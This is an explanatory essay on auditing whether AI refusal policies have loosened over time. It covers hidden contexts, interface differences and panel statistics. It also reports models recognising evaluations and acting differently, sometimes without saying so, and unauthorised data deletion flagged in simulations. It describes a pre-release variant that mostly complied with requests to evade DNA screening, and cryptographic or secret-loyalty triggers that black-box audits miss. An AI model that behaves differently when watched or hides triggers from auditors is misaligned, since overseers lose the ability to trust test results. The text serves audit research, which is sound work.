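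An auditor can run the probes several times on the first day and count later differences as a change only if they exceed that day's variation. This baseline also moves a little, since same-day agreement in the five-day series ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%. A detector that compares averages can allow for steady noise, but an increase in server load might still look like a model change. Border inputs may be especially vulnerable, because rounding noise is part of what makes near-ties visible. The live trial of border inputs reduced this risk by counting only changes that lasted at least four days.

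### Combining fingerprints with refusals

An auditor who runs both a fingerprint and a refusal panel can get four combinations of results. The table applies when the requests, the known context and the judge have stayed the same, and any change is larger than normal variation. If refusals rose instead of falling, "tightened" would replace "loosened".

| | Refusals fell | Refusals didn't change |
|---|---|---|
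| Fingerprint changed | The policy loosened, and a change to the system is a likely cause | The system changed, but there is no sign of a loosening on these requests |
| Fingerprint didn't change | The policy loosened through something the probes don't reach, or a hidden part of the context changed | There is no sign of a change in either |

The evidence for a loosening always comes from the refusals, but a fingerprint can help date the change and suggest a cause. In the token-probability study, endpoints changed about 0.86 times a year on average, so the chance of an unrelated change in any given week was under 2%. If refusals dropped in the same week as the fingerprint changed, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The timing is much weaker evidence on an unstable endpoint. Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every new fingerprint from one company's version of Kimi K2 counted as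 a change.

A changed fingerprint alone doesn't show that the boundary loosened. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues didn't measure refusals, but a hardware switch gives little reason to expect a different refusal policy. The most sensitive detectors can respond to a single training step on ordinary conversations, even though that step may have no measurable effect on refusals.

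An unchanged fingerprint is even easier to misread. Suppose a company relaxes a filter that checks only questions about viruses. A request for the name of a bird would get the same replies as before, while the refusal rate for virology questions could fall sharply. Gemini's rise in refusals between BioTIER's two runs came through the API's blocking codes, so harmless probes might have missed it. Harmless API probes could also miss a change to a system prompt that a company uses only on its website or adds only to conversations on sensitive subjects.

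Probes can fail to reveal a system prompt even when the provider adds it to them. Parikh added a one-line system prompt to 14 models and could still identify them 91% to 94% of the time by asking 31 questions four times each. Identifying the model therefore doesn't show that its instructions are unchanged. Methods that look for any shift in the replies are more likely to detect a new prompt, but only if the provider adds it to the probes.

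The bill for the panel's own requests can partly fill this gap. Providers charge for input tokens, which often include hidden text placed before the user's message. Parikh found that the same one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on xAI's Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. If the charge for an unchanged panel request suddenly rises, the provider has probably added text, even if the fingerprint is the same. A steady charge is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because a new prompt could be the same length as the old one or might not be billed. Five models in Parikh's study could give the current date even though no billed tokens accounted for it.

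An auditor could run a cheap detector every hour and send the refusal panel whenever it detects a change. The auditor should also send the panel on a regular schedule, because a change confined to a filter might never trigger the detector. Extra runs don't invalidate the betting test as long as there are enough saved replies, because its 5% limit holds however often the auditor looks.

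## Contexts the auditor cannot see or set

A panel holds constant only the parts of the context that the auditor controls. Companies also adjust their systems to facts that never appear in the conversation, such as an estimate of the user's age or a flag on the account. If one of these changes between January and April, the same text from the same account can get a different reply even though the policy has not changed. Unrecorded context can therefore mislead an auditor who uses a single account, just as it can mislead one who uses pooled logs.

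### Contexts that companies describe

Auditors can easily overlook the interface. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's website and apps start every conversation with a system prompt that Anthropic updates from time to time, and these updates don't apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats get different text. An auditor who tests only through the API would miss a loosening that came from the website's prompt. RefusalBench's results for Claude also cover a single access path.

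In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate which accounts on its consumer plans probably belong to someone under 18. The estimate draws on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and any age they have given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that an account may move from the adult version to the teen version, and adds that verifying as an adult removes the extra protections. If these changes happened partway through a panel, the move to the teen version would look like a tightening and the verification would look like a loosening. OpenAI emails the account holder about a move to the teen version, so the auditor can at least date that change.

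An account's limits can also depend on the user's country. Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the EU would get age prediction some weeks later because of regional requirements. For a while, two similar accounts in Paris and New York could have had different limits.

OpenAI also relaxes its safeguards for approved users. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists three levels for GPT-5.5: the default safeguards, more precise safeguards for verified defensive work, and a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised testing of attacks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the highest tier at that time unlocked a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive security tasks. The programme is now called Daybreak, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* includes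 instructions to check that users are in the approved workspace and the intended API project. One person could therefore get a refusal in one project and an answer in another on the same day.

A developer can loosen a safety boundary for certain users only. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the model would refuse to write working demonstrations of security flaws, and that less restrictive safeguards would follow through Daybreak. An auditor with an ordinary account would never see that change.

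Some contexts depend on what the user did earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, so a new chat may still be affected by the auditor's earlier ones. An auditor who sends hundreds of dangerous requests may well be flagged.

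Companies can also route requests to different models or settings. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes automatically directing users identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with its own policies, which may run on the same model. Together AI's redirected Mistral endpoint is a clearer example of routing between models.

New versions often arrive in stages. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and the API over the following days. A model's name may not identify a fixed version either. In the system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

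| Context | What an outsider can vary | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whether the request goes through the website, an app or the API | The hidden prompt and filters |
| Estimated age | The age given at sign-up, and whether to verify as an adult | The estimate for an unverified account |
| Country | Where the testers and their accounts are | Which local rules the company applies |
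| Trusted access | Nothing, unless the auditor qualifies or works with someone who does | The settings for each tier |
| Memory and risk flags | Whether memory is on, and whether the account is new | Seeing or clearing a flag |
| Routing | The model requested | The model that answers, although fingerprints can help identify it |
| Staged rollout | The type of account or plan | Which accounts get the new version first |

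A model's behavior may change greatly between versions in a context that outsiders can't access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help evade DNA suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100%.

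The variants with full production safeguards refused everything throughout because the filters blocked the requests. SecureBio notes that OpenAI can disable those filters for trusted users. If the early variant had reached such users, the refusal rate they saw could have fallen from 100% to about 2% while every public panel still showed 100%.

### One statement through two interfaces

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, measured how much the interface and the date can affect a model's answers. They asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100, giving only a whole number with no comment. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution and stretched them into a pseudo-scientific case for keeping ethnic groups genetically separate.

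The models rated two control statements under the same instructions. One was a textbook account of natural selection, and the other claimed that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise. Every model's ratings averaged at least 95 for the first and at most 5 for the second, and no model refused to rate either.

The researchers collected replies in four rounds: 27 October to 3 November 2025, 8 to 11 November, 23 to 24 November, and 14 to 15 February 2026. The first two rounds were exploratory and covered four models, while the last two covered 20 or more. Each condition had 15 to 30 runs. The API runs used a temperature of 0. For the websites, they typed the prompts by hand into new chats, using two accounts per model.

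In the first round, scores from Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. In the second round, two weeks later, they all fell between 70 and 75. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. On 7 November, Elon Musk had reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation.

The steady API scores act as a control. A change to a model shared by both interfaces would probably have moved both sets of scores, so a change specific to the website, such as a new system prompt, is a better explanation. These scores were ratings rather than refusals, but an auditor could also use a second interface as a control for a refusal panel.

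By February, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API, while 13 of its 15 website replies were 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgement. The zeros could also be refusals, since the instructions allowed only a number. A judge that counted every number as an answer would miss this possibility.

Whether the website was stricter or more lenient than the API varied among other models. GPT-4.1 rated the statement 22 points lower on the website than through the API in early November, and Gemini 3 Pro rated it 21 points higher on the website in February. An auditor therefore can't use a standard correction to predict a model's behaviour on one interface from its behaviour on the other.

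### Did the refusals erode?

Only two models ever refused to rate the pseudo-scientific statement, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 Chat. The table shows their refusals alongside those of later versions:

| | Interface | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Website | 15 of 15 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | 0 of 20 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | API | Not tested | None |
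| Claude Opus 4.6 | Website | Not tested | None |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | API | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | API | Not tested | 0 of 20 |

Scarso and colleagues conclude that the refusals eroded in the next version of each model. *Fisher's exact test*, which works well with small counts, can help check this. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in nine of 40 runs, six on the first date and three on the second. If the date made no difference, any nine runs were equally likely to be the refusals, and chance would split them at least this unevenly about 45% of the time. The fall is therefore no evidence that GPT-5.1 Chat changed.

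It is also not evidence that the model stayed the same, because the samples were too small. Reliably detecting a real drop from 30% to 15% would take about 118 runs at each date.

GPT-5.1 Chat refused in nine of 40 runs across both dates, and GPT-5.2 Chat refused in none of 20. The p-value is 0.02, which is weak evidence that the newer version refuses less. Pooling the dates assumes that GPT-5.1 Chat's refusal rate was the same in November and February. Its November refusals are also what drew attention to it, which creates the same selection effect as retesting only refused requests. The February runs alone avoid both problems, but the difference between three refusals in 20 and none in 20 has a p-value of 0.23.

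The evidence from Claude is much stronger. If the interface made no difference, the chance of all 15 refusals coming from the website and none from the 20 API runs would be about three in ten billion, so random variation between replies isn't a plausible explanation.

The test doesn't identify the cause, however. The website's system prompt is an obvious candidate, but the two interfaces may also have had different filters or sampling settings. The accounts could matter too. Fisher's test treats the 15 website runs as independent, but they came from only two accounts. If half of all accounts were always refused, two accounts chosen at random would both be refused a quarter of the time.

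Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 both answered this request through the API, so Claude's refusals didn't erode there. On the website, refusals fell between Opus 4.1 in November and Opus 4.6 in February, by too much to be chance even if Opus 4.6 had only a handful of runs. The boundary on the website probably did loosen on this request for accounts like these two, unless a hidden context changed as well. But the researchers didn't test Opus 4.5 on the website, so the data can't show that the refusals disappeared within a single release. They could have ended with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, or with a new system prompt.

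### Repeating one prompt across accounts

An auditor can look for hidden differences between several accounts by sending the same request many times from each. The trials should take place on the same day, in new conversations and in random order.

Suppose ten accounts send the request ten times each, and the system refuses 50 of the 100 requests. If every request had the same 50% chance of refusal, most accounts would have around five refusals. The variance of these counts, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, would be about 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If instead the system always refuses half the accounts and never refuses the other half, every count is either ten or zero. Each is five away from the mean, so the variance is 25.

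For n trials per account, an average refusal rate p and a variance σ² between the accounts' own refusal rates, the expected variance of the counts is:

n × p × (1 − p) + n × (n − 1) × σ²

The first term comes from chance and the second from the hidden context. In the example, σ² is 0.25, so the hidden context adds 22.5 to the 2.5 expected from chance.

To test whether the accounts are treated differently, the auditor adds up the squared distances from the mean and divides by the variance expected from chance. Here that gives 250 / 2.5 = 100. If all ten accounts got the same treatment, the result would exceed 16.9 only about 5% of the time.

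Smaller differences take more trials to detect. If half the accounts had a refusal rate of 60% and the other half 40%, the result would average about 12 with ten trials per account, and the auditor would usually miss the difference. With 100 trials per account, it would average about 49, and the auditor would almost always detect the difference.

More trials won't reveal a hidden context that affects few accounts if none of those accounts are in the sample. A random sample of ten accounts has a 35% chance of missing a context that applies to one account in ten. The auditor would need 29 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected account.

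Ten accounts the auditor opened last week are also a poor sample of the public. They are all new and may share a payment card or internet connection, so the system could treat them all alike but treat established users differently. Volunteers' existing accounts give more variety, though the auditor then has to ask what each volunteer has used the system for.

The check can detect a hidden context only if it stays with an account. If the system randomly sends each message to a strict or a lenient model, every account has the same refusal rate, and the variance is indistinguishable from chance. Trials can also affect one another. If an account gets more refusals in its last few trials than in its first few, the repeated requests may have triggered a safeguard.

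When accounts get different treatment, an auditor comparing two dates should count accounts, not trials. Suppose the auditor runs ten trials on each account. In January, eight of ten accounts always get refusals, and in April, five of ten different accounts always do. Comparing 80 refusals in 100 trials with 50 in 100 gives a p-value below 0.0001. But if each account's treatment is fixed, the auditor has made only ten observations at each date, and comparing eight accounts with five gives a p-value of 0.35. Using the same accounts at both dates would help, but if three switched from refusals to answers and none switched the other way, the p-value would still be 0.25.

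When refusal rates differ between accounts, the auditor still doesn't know why. To test a possible cause, the auditor can divide new accounts into groups that differ in one feature, such as country or age verification, and compare the groups' refusal rates.

### When a system recognises a test

Some models can detect clues that they are being tested and may change their behaviour in response. Unlike an account tier, these clues may come from the auditor's own prompts. They might include exam-like wording, an unrealistic scenario or a long series of similar requests.

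The latest models appear to notice such clues more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had also adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal boundary for high-risk requests after finding that the model had become less resistant to attempts to trick it. If refusals on a panel of dangerous requests rose with that release, either change could be responsible.

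Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of those settings. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence for or against GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

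These figures count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can be too low. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested. Anthropic added that other analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. An outside auditor usually can't see the full reasoning, and so can't even count these mentions.

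A system that recognises tests can distort a panel's results even if its treatment of ordinary users never changes. Suppose it refuses one kind of request 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 10% of the panel's requests in January, the panel's refusal rate is 63%. If a new version recognises half of them in April, the rate rises to 75%, although the system still refuses ordinary users 60% of the time. It does refuse the panel's exact requests more often, but those requests no longer represent ordinary use.

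The same effect could hide a loosening. If the refusal rate for ordinary users fell from 60% to 36% while recognition rose from 10% to 50%, the panel's refusal rate would still be 63%. Recognition also doesn't always make a model more cautious. OpenAI points out that a model may behave carelessly because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment.

Realistic prompts reduce the problem by removing clues that the model is being tested. The auditor can use requests from real conversations, with the users' permission, and keep the ordinary messages that came before them. The less information a model has about whether it is in a test, the less its behavior can differ between tests and ordinary use. But even a weak clue allows a sizeable difference, and the auditor cannot directly measure how much information remains.

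OpenAI's attempt to build realistic simulations suggests how hard it is to remove every clue that a run is a test. It took 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there with simulated tools. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Different models had produced that traffic, so the figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which another model tried to identify the genuine run. That model mistakenly chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

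In this simulation, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for actions such as deleting data without permission. The reduction was about 57% on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so openly expressed suspicion probably doesn't explain the improvement. The models could still have recognised some tests without saying so.

An outside auditor can try a context pair, sending the same dangerous request once in a natural conversation and once with an obvious sign that it is a test. A consistent difference between the responses would show that the system responds to that sign. If there is no difference, the system may not respond to the sign, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. The request itself can suggest a test, since few ordinary users ask for such things, and rewriting it to sound more ordinary may change what it asks for.

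## What no set of questions can show, and what further access adds

An auditor's questions can reveal a loosening only if some of them reach a context where the policy changed. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how much an auditor can miss when few questions do. The paper compares a safe system with an unsafe one that responds identically except to certain inputs, called *triggers*. These make up a share e of the auditor's questions and a larger share δ (delta) of ordinary use.

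An auditor looking for a loosening has the same problem when comparing one system at two dates. Suppose a company relaxes its policy in April, but only for requests that come after a hundred turns of conversation. One in 1,000 of the auditor's trials is that long, so e is 0.001. One in five ordinary users who make these requests has been talking for that long, so δ is 0.2.

### The chance of missing every long conversation

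If the auditor picks trials at random, each one has a chance of 1 − e of missing the long conversations. The chance that all m trials miss them is:

(1 − e)^m

| Random trials | Chance that none is a long conversation, with e = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |

The first hit takes 1,000 trials on average. To keep the chance of no hits down to η, the auditor needs about ln(1/η)/e trials. Srivastava's example uses the same e and gives 2,996 trials for a 95% chance of at least one hit and 4,606 for 99%. Repeated samples of the same conversation don't count as separate trials, so sampling 300 conversations ten times each gives the auditor 300 chances to hit the right context, not 3,000.

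One hit is enough only if the system has gone from always refusing to always answering. Suppose instead that the refusal rate after a hundred turns fell from 90% to 60%. A single answer would prove little, because the system already answered a tenth of the time. To detect that fall reliably, the auditor would need about 32 replies from long conversations at each date, which would take about 32,000 random trials per date. An auditor who hadn't recorded the length of the conversations would see only the overall rate, which would fall by 0.03 percentage points. If the system refuses 90% of the time in all other conversations, detecting that fall would take about 16 million trials at each date.

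### How wrong the estimate can be

If every trial misses the changed context, the transcripts are equally probable whether or not the policy changed. The auditor still has to estimate how often the system refuses in ordinary use. Srivastava works with a general measure of harm, but the argument is the same for refusal rates. Let L be the difference between the two policies' refusal rates in the rare context. The two possible rates in ordinary use are then δL apart, and no single estimate can be close to both. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the auditor uses, the average error for at least one of the two systems is at least:

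(δL / 4) × (1 − e)^m

When m × e is no more than 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24. In the example, suppose that after a hundred turns the system used to always refuse and now always answers. L is 100 points and δL is 20 points. With 160 trials, the auditor's average error would be at least about 4.2 points under one of the two policies. With 1,000 trials, this lower bound falls to 1.8 points.

The formula for these bounds can be doubled. If all the trials miss, the auditor gives the same estimate under both policies, so the two errors add up to at least δL and average at least δL/2.

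### Why choosing questions cleverly may not help

In the worst case, following up a surprising answer with similar questions doesn't help auditors find triggers. Srivastava shows this by constructing systems whose triggers have nothing in common. A hash function assigns every possible input a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the input is a trigger if its number is below e. Two nearly identical requests get unrelated numbers, so finding that one question isn't a trigger doesn't help an auditor choose the next. Each new question has the same chance e of being a trigger, and the chance of finding one in m questions is at most m × e.

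The error bound for this case is much weaker:

(eL / 4) × (1 − m × e)

When e is 0.001, it can't exceed 0.025 percentage points. Randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in ordinary use as among the auditor's questions, so missing them hardly affects the estimate.

Real contexts are easier to search because they fall into categories, such as conversation length, country, interface and claimed occupation, so an auditor can list them and test each one. Dividing the same 3,000 trials evenly among 60 named contexts would put 50 in each. This works only for contexts the auditor has thought of and can set.

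### What the cryptographic result assumes

Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers that are common in ordinary use but that an auditor can't find. A *trapdoor one-way function* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input to the system has two parts, a text and a code. The system applies the function to the code and behaves unsafely if the result matches the text. Anyone with the key can compute the right code for any text, so every request in ordinary use can be a trigger. An auditor who guesses has a one in 2ⁿ chance per question, where n is the length of the code in bits.

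The result depends on several assumptions:

- Trapdoor one-way functions exist, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved.
- The auditor has a realistic amount of computing time.
- The auditor can't calculate the function forwards. Otherwise they could pick any code, work out the matching text and send both.
- The auditor has no access to ordinary traffic. With one user's complete input, including the code, they could send it again and see the unsafe behaviour.

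A company could get the same effect without any cryptography by relaxing its policy only for accounts with a flag that outsiders can't set. OpenAI's programme for approved security researchers works roughly like this. For an auditor with an ordinary account, e is then zero, so they will miss the change however many questions they send.

### What "no change" is worth

The same formula gives a limit on how much could have changed when the auditor finds no changes. Setting (1 − e)^m equal to 5% gives e ≈ 3/m, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If 300 random trials reveal no changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the policy changed for at most about 1% of the trials they could have drawn. With 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%.

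This assumes every changed request would reveal the change. Suppose the system always refused certain requests in January and refuses them 60% of the time in April. With one reply per request at each date, each changed request has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so the limit rises from 3/m to 7.5/m. With five replies per request in April, the chance rises to 92% and the limit falls to about 3.3/m.

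The limit also covers only the contexts from which the auditor drew the trials. If all 300 were short conversations through the API, the limit doesn't cover changes in long conversations or on the website. The rule doesn't apply directly to requests chosen because they were near the boundary, since those aren't a random sample of what people ask.

### How likely is the worst case?

Srivastava says that the bounds concern specially constructed systems and don't imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The shifts that BioTIER measured were spread across many themes. If a loosening changes the responses to 15% of requests outright, 20 random requests would miss it only about 4% of the time.

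Some changes are narrow, as when a company relaxes its safeguards for verified users. If the company announces the change, the auditor knows which context to ask about, even if they can't get access to it. The difficult case is a narrow change that is unannounced. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits of a narrowly hidden behaviour failed when the auditors didn't know what to look for.

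### The debate over black-box access

Before Srivastava's paper, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. *White-box access* covers the model's weights and internal calculations. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the company built and runs the system, such as code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

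Several objections to black-box audits apply directly to refusals. A system has too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can change the system's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying problem. Black-box access also prevents an auditor from studying a filter separately from the rest of the system. Asking the system to explain itself doesn't solve these problems, because the reasons a language model gives often don't match how it reached its answer.

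Casper and colleagues also think white-box access can give better evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any set of examples. An auditor could run the same test for a claimed occupation, but it would rarely rule out a problem, because the model's internal activity will almost certainly contain some trace of a statement like "I am a nurse", whether or not that trace affects refusals.

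Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the minimum an auditor should get. They contrast it with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights, each of which can lead to many different models and so can't reveal exactly how the finished one behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

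They list several advantages of black-box tests. The tests expose few trade secrets, cost little to repeat and can cover situations that haven't arisen yet. The same test also works on different systems and after a developer changes a model's architecture. An auditor can therefore run a panel, sending January's requests to April's system without knowing what the company changed.

Cen and Alur go too far when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice, because a system may detect a test or treat the auditor's account differently. But they accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient and can't reveal what the developers intended. Casper and colleagues agree that being able to query a system is useful.

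The two papers therefore conflict less than the first one's title suggests, and which is right about a loosened boundary depends on the claim. With black-box access, an auditor can show that the refusal rate fell for a particular request in a context they can hold fixed, but can't show that the rate stayed the same everywhere or identify which part of the system changed.

The conclusion of an audit also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. If the presumption is that a policy hasn't loosened, untested contexts count in the company's favour. If the company has to show that nothing loosened, black-box tests alone can never be enough, and the company would have to open its records.

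In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* called for evaluators to work inside AI companies with access equivalent to an employee's. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also co-authored the paper by Casper and colleagues. Apollo argues that testing only the final version of a model is insufficient, partly because serious risks can arise inside a company before release. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, a point that also applies to refusals after release.

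### What each record would settle

Each further kind of access would answer a different part of the question:

| Item | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated change log | When each part of the system changed | How much refusals changed |
| Dated system prompts | Whether the instructions changed, and on which interface | How far the model followed them |
| Filter records | Whether a filter or the model refused | What the model would have written, unless the company keeps blocked drafts |
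| Routing and account records | Which model and safeguards each request got | How often each combination would refuse other requests |
| An archived version that still runs | The earlier refusal rate for any request the auditor can send | Contexts that nobody tries |
| Token probabilities | Small changes in the model's tendency to refuse | Changes in the filters |
| Weights | Whether the model itself changed | Changes in filters, prompts and routing |

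A dated change log would save the most work. If an entry for 3 March showed that the company had relaxed its policy for conversations past a hundred turns, the auditor could test only long conversations from before and after that date. About 32 replies from each side would then replace 32,000 random trials, provided the auditor had the earlier replies or could still run the earlier version. The guidelines quoted in the Raine case were also dated, but they described what OpenAI wanted, not what it had changed in the running system.

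Such information can stay inside a company for years. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave "reactions" such as the angry-face emoji five times the weight of a like. Facebook didn't detect the resulting problems until 2019, and the public learned of them only in 2021, from a whistleblower. A company's log may also be incomplete. An auditor can check it by looking for lasting changes in the endpoint's fingerprint that have no matching log entry, which would need an explanation.

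Dated system prompts would let the auditor separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. The auditor could run January's and April's prompts on the current model with the same requests. If the refusal rates differ, the change in prompt affects refusals on that model. This doesn't fully replace a test of the January system, because an older model might have followed the same prompt differently.

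Routing and account records would show which accounts a company had moved to looser safeguards. The auditor could then tell a loosening rolled out in stages from a change in how users describe themselves, which unlabelled transcripts don't allow. The records would also give each context's share of requests and its refusal rate, so the auditor could use Kitagawa's formula without guessing the shares.

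If someone discovered a suspicious context in April, an auditor with access to an archived January version could test it there too, filling in the missing half of the date pair. Casper and colleagues similarly list old and new versions of a model's weights among the things that help auditors judge whether a developer's fix worked. An archive for testing refusals would need the prompts, filters, routing rules and settings as well as the weights. The company could keep all this on its own servers, because the auditor needs only to send requests and read the replies. Black-box access to the old system may therefore be more useful than white-box access to the new one.

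With records, an auditor could also conclude that the refusal policy was the same in April as in January in every context, including those nobody has tested. No number of questions could support that conclusion. It holds if every file that shapes an answer is unchanged and the system uses no outside information that could have changed. The auditor could check the files by comparing their hashes, since different files practically never produce the same hash. But the list of files would have to be complete, and the auditor would need some assurance that the company actually serves the files it has shown them.

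Token probabilities make small changes easier to detect. Suppose the chance that a model begins with a refusal falls from 90% to 88%. An auditor counting refusals would need about 3,800 replies at each date to detect that reliably, while one who could read the probabilities might need only a few. But the rest of a reply may not match its opening, and hidden reasoning may determine whether the model refuses, so the auditor should check the probabilities against full replies. The probabilities also don't show how the model behaves in contexts the auditor hasn't tried.

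### How weights alone can miss a loosening

Suppose a filter blocks a share f of attempts at a certain request, and the model refuses a share g of those that get through. The overall refusal rate is:

r = f + (1 − f) × g

| | Blocked by the filter (f) | Refused by the model (g) | Overall refusal rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| April, weaker filter and same weights | 20% | 50% | 60% |
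| April, stronger filter and looser model | 90% | 10% | 91% |

In the second row, the policy loosened by 30 points, but an auditor who compared the weights would find them identical. In the third row, tests on the weights alone would show a much looser model, although users get slightly more refusals than before. A new system prompt causes the same problem, because it can change g without changing the weights.

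Access to the weights still helps auditors find contexts to test. Casper and colleagues explain that auditors with white-box access can search for failures using gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output, instead of relying on chance. The auditors could then try any input they found on the deployed system to see whether it also gets past the filters. Even a cryptographic trigger may be less secure if the check for it is in the weights, because an auditor who could isolate and run that part could compute the function forwards.

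### Correcting an imperfect probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An auditor might train one to recognise when the model is in a state where it refuses less often, and then run it on real conversations. To estimate how common the state is when the probe makes mistakes, Srivastava gives a formula equivalent to Rogan and Gladen's correction for a judge's labels. If q is the share of conversations in which the probe detects the state, and Se and Sp are the probe's sensitivity and specificity, the true share p is:

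p = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the probe has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and detects the state in 5% of conversations. The corrected share is (5 − 2)/0.88, or about 3.4%. With 10,000 conversations, the margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, assuming the auditor knows the probe's error rates exactly.

The correction works badly when the state is very rare. If only 0.1% of conversations involved it, the same probe would flag about 2.1% of them, and about 96% of those flags would be false alarms. If the true specificity were 97.9% instead of 98%, the corrected estimate would more than double. A probe is therefore most useful on ordinary traffic, where the state may be much more common than among the auditor's own questions. Srivastava's method assumes access to such traffic, which the company would have to provide.

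Srivastava also offers a correction for the average harm in each state, which an auditor could try to use for refusal rates, but it doesn't work. Suppose the system always refuses in one state and never in the other, half the conversations are in each, and the probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives a refusal rate of 112% for the first state, because it leaves out how often the probe gives each result. The paper's estimate of the number of conversations needed relies on this correction, so the estimate needs a new proof before auditors use it. The formula for p is unaffected.

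As with a judge, the auditor has to measure the probe's error rates separately at each date.

### The access evaluators have now

Anthropic currently gives unusually broad access to one outside group, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October 2026. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

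Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. The report examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not refusals. If METR studied a loosened safety boundary on similar terms, the public might learn that the policy had changed without seeing the log entry or filter setting that proved it.

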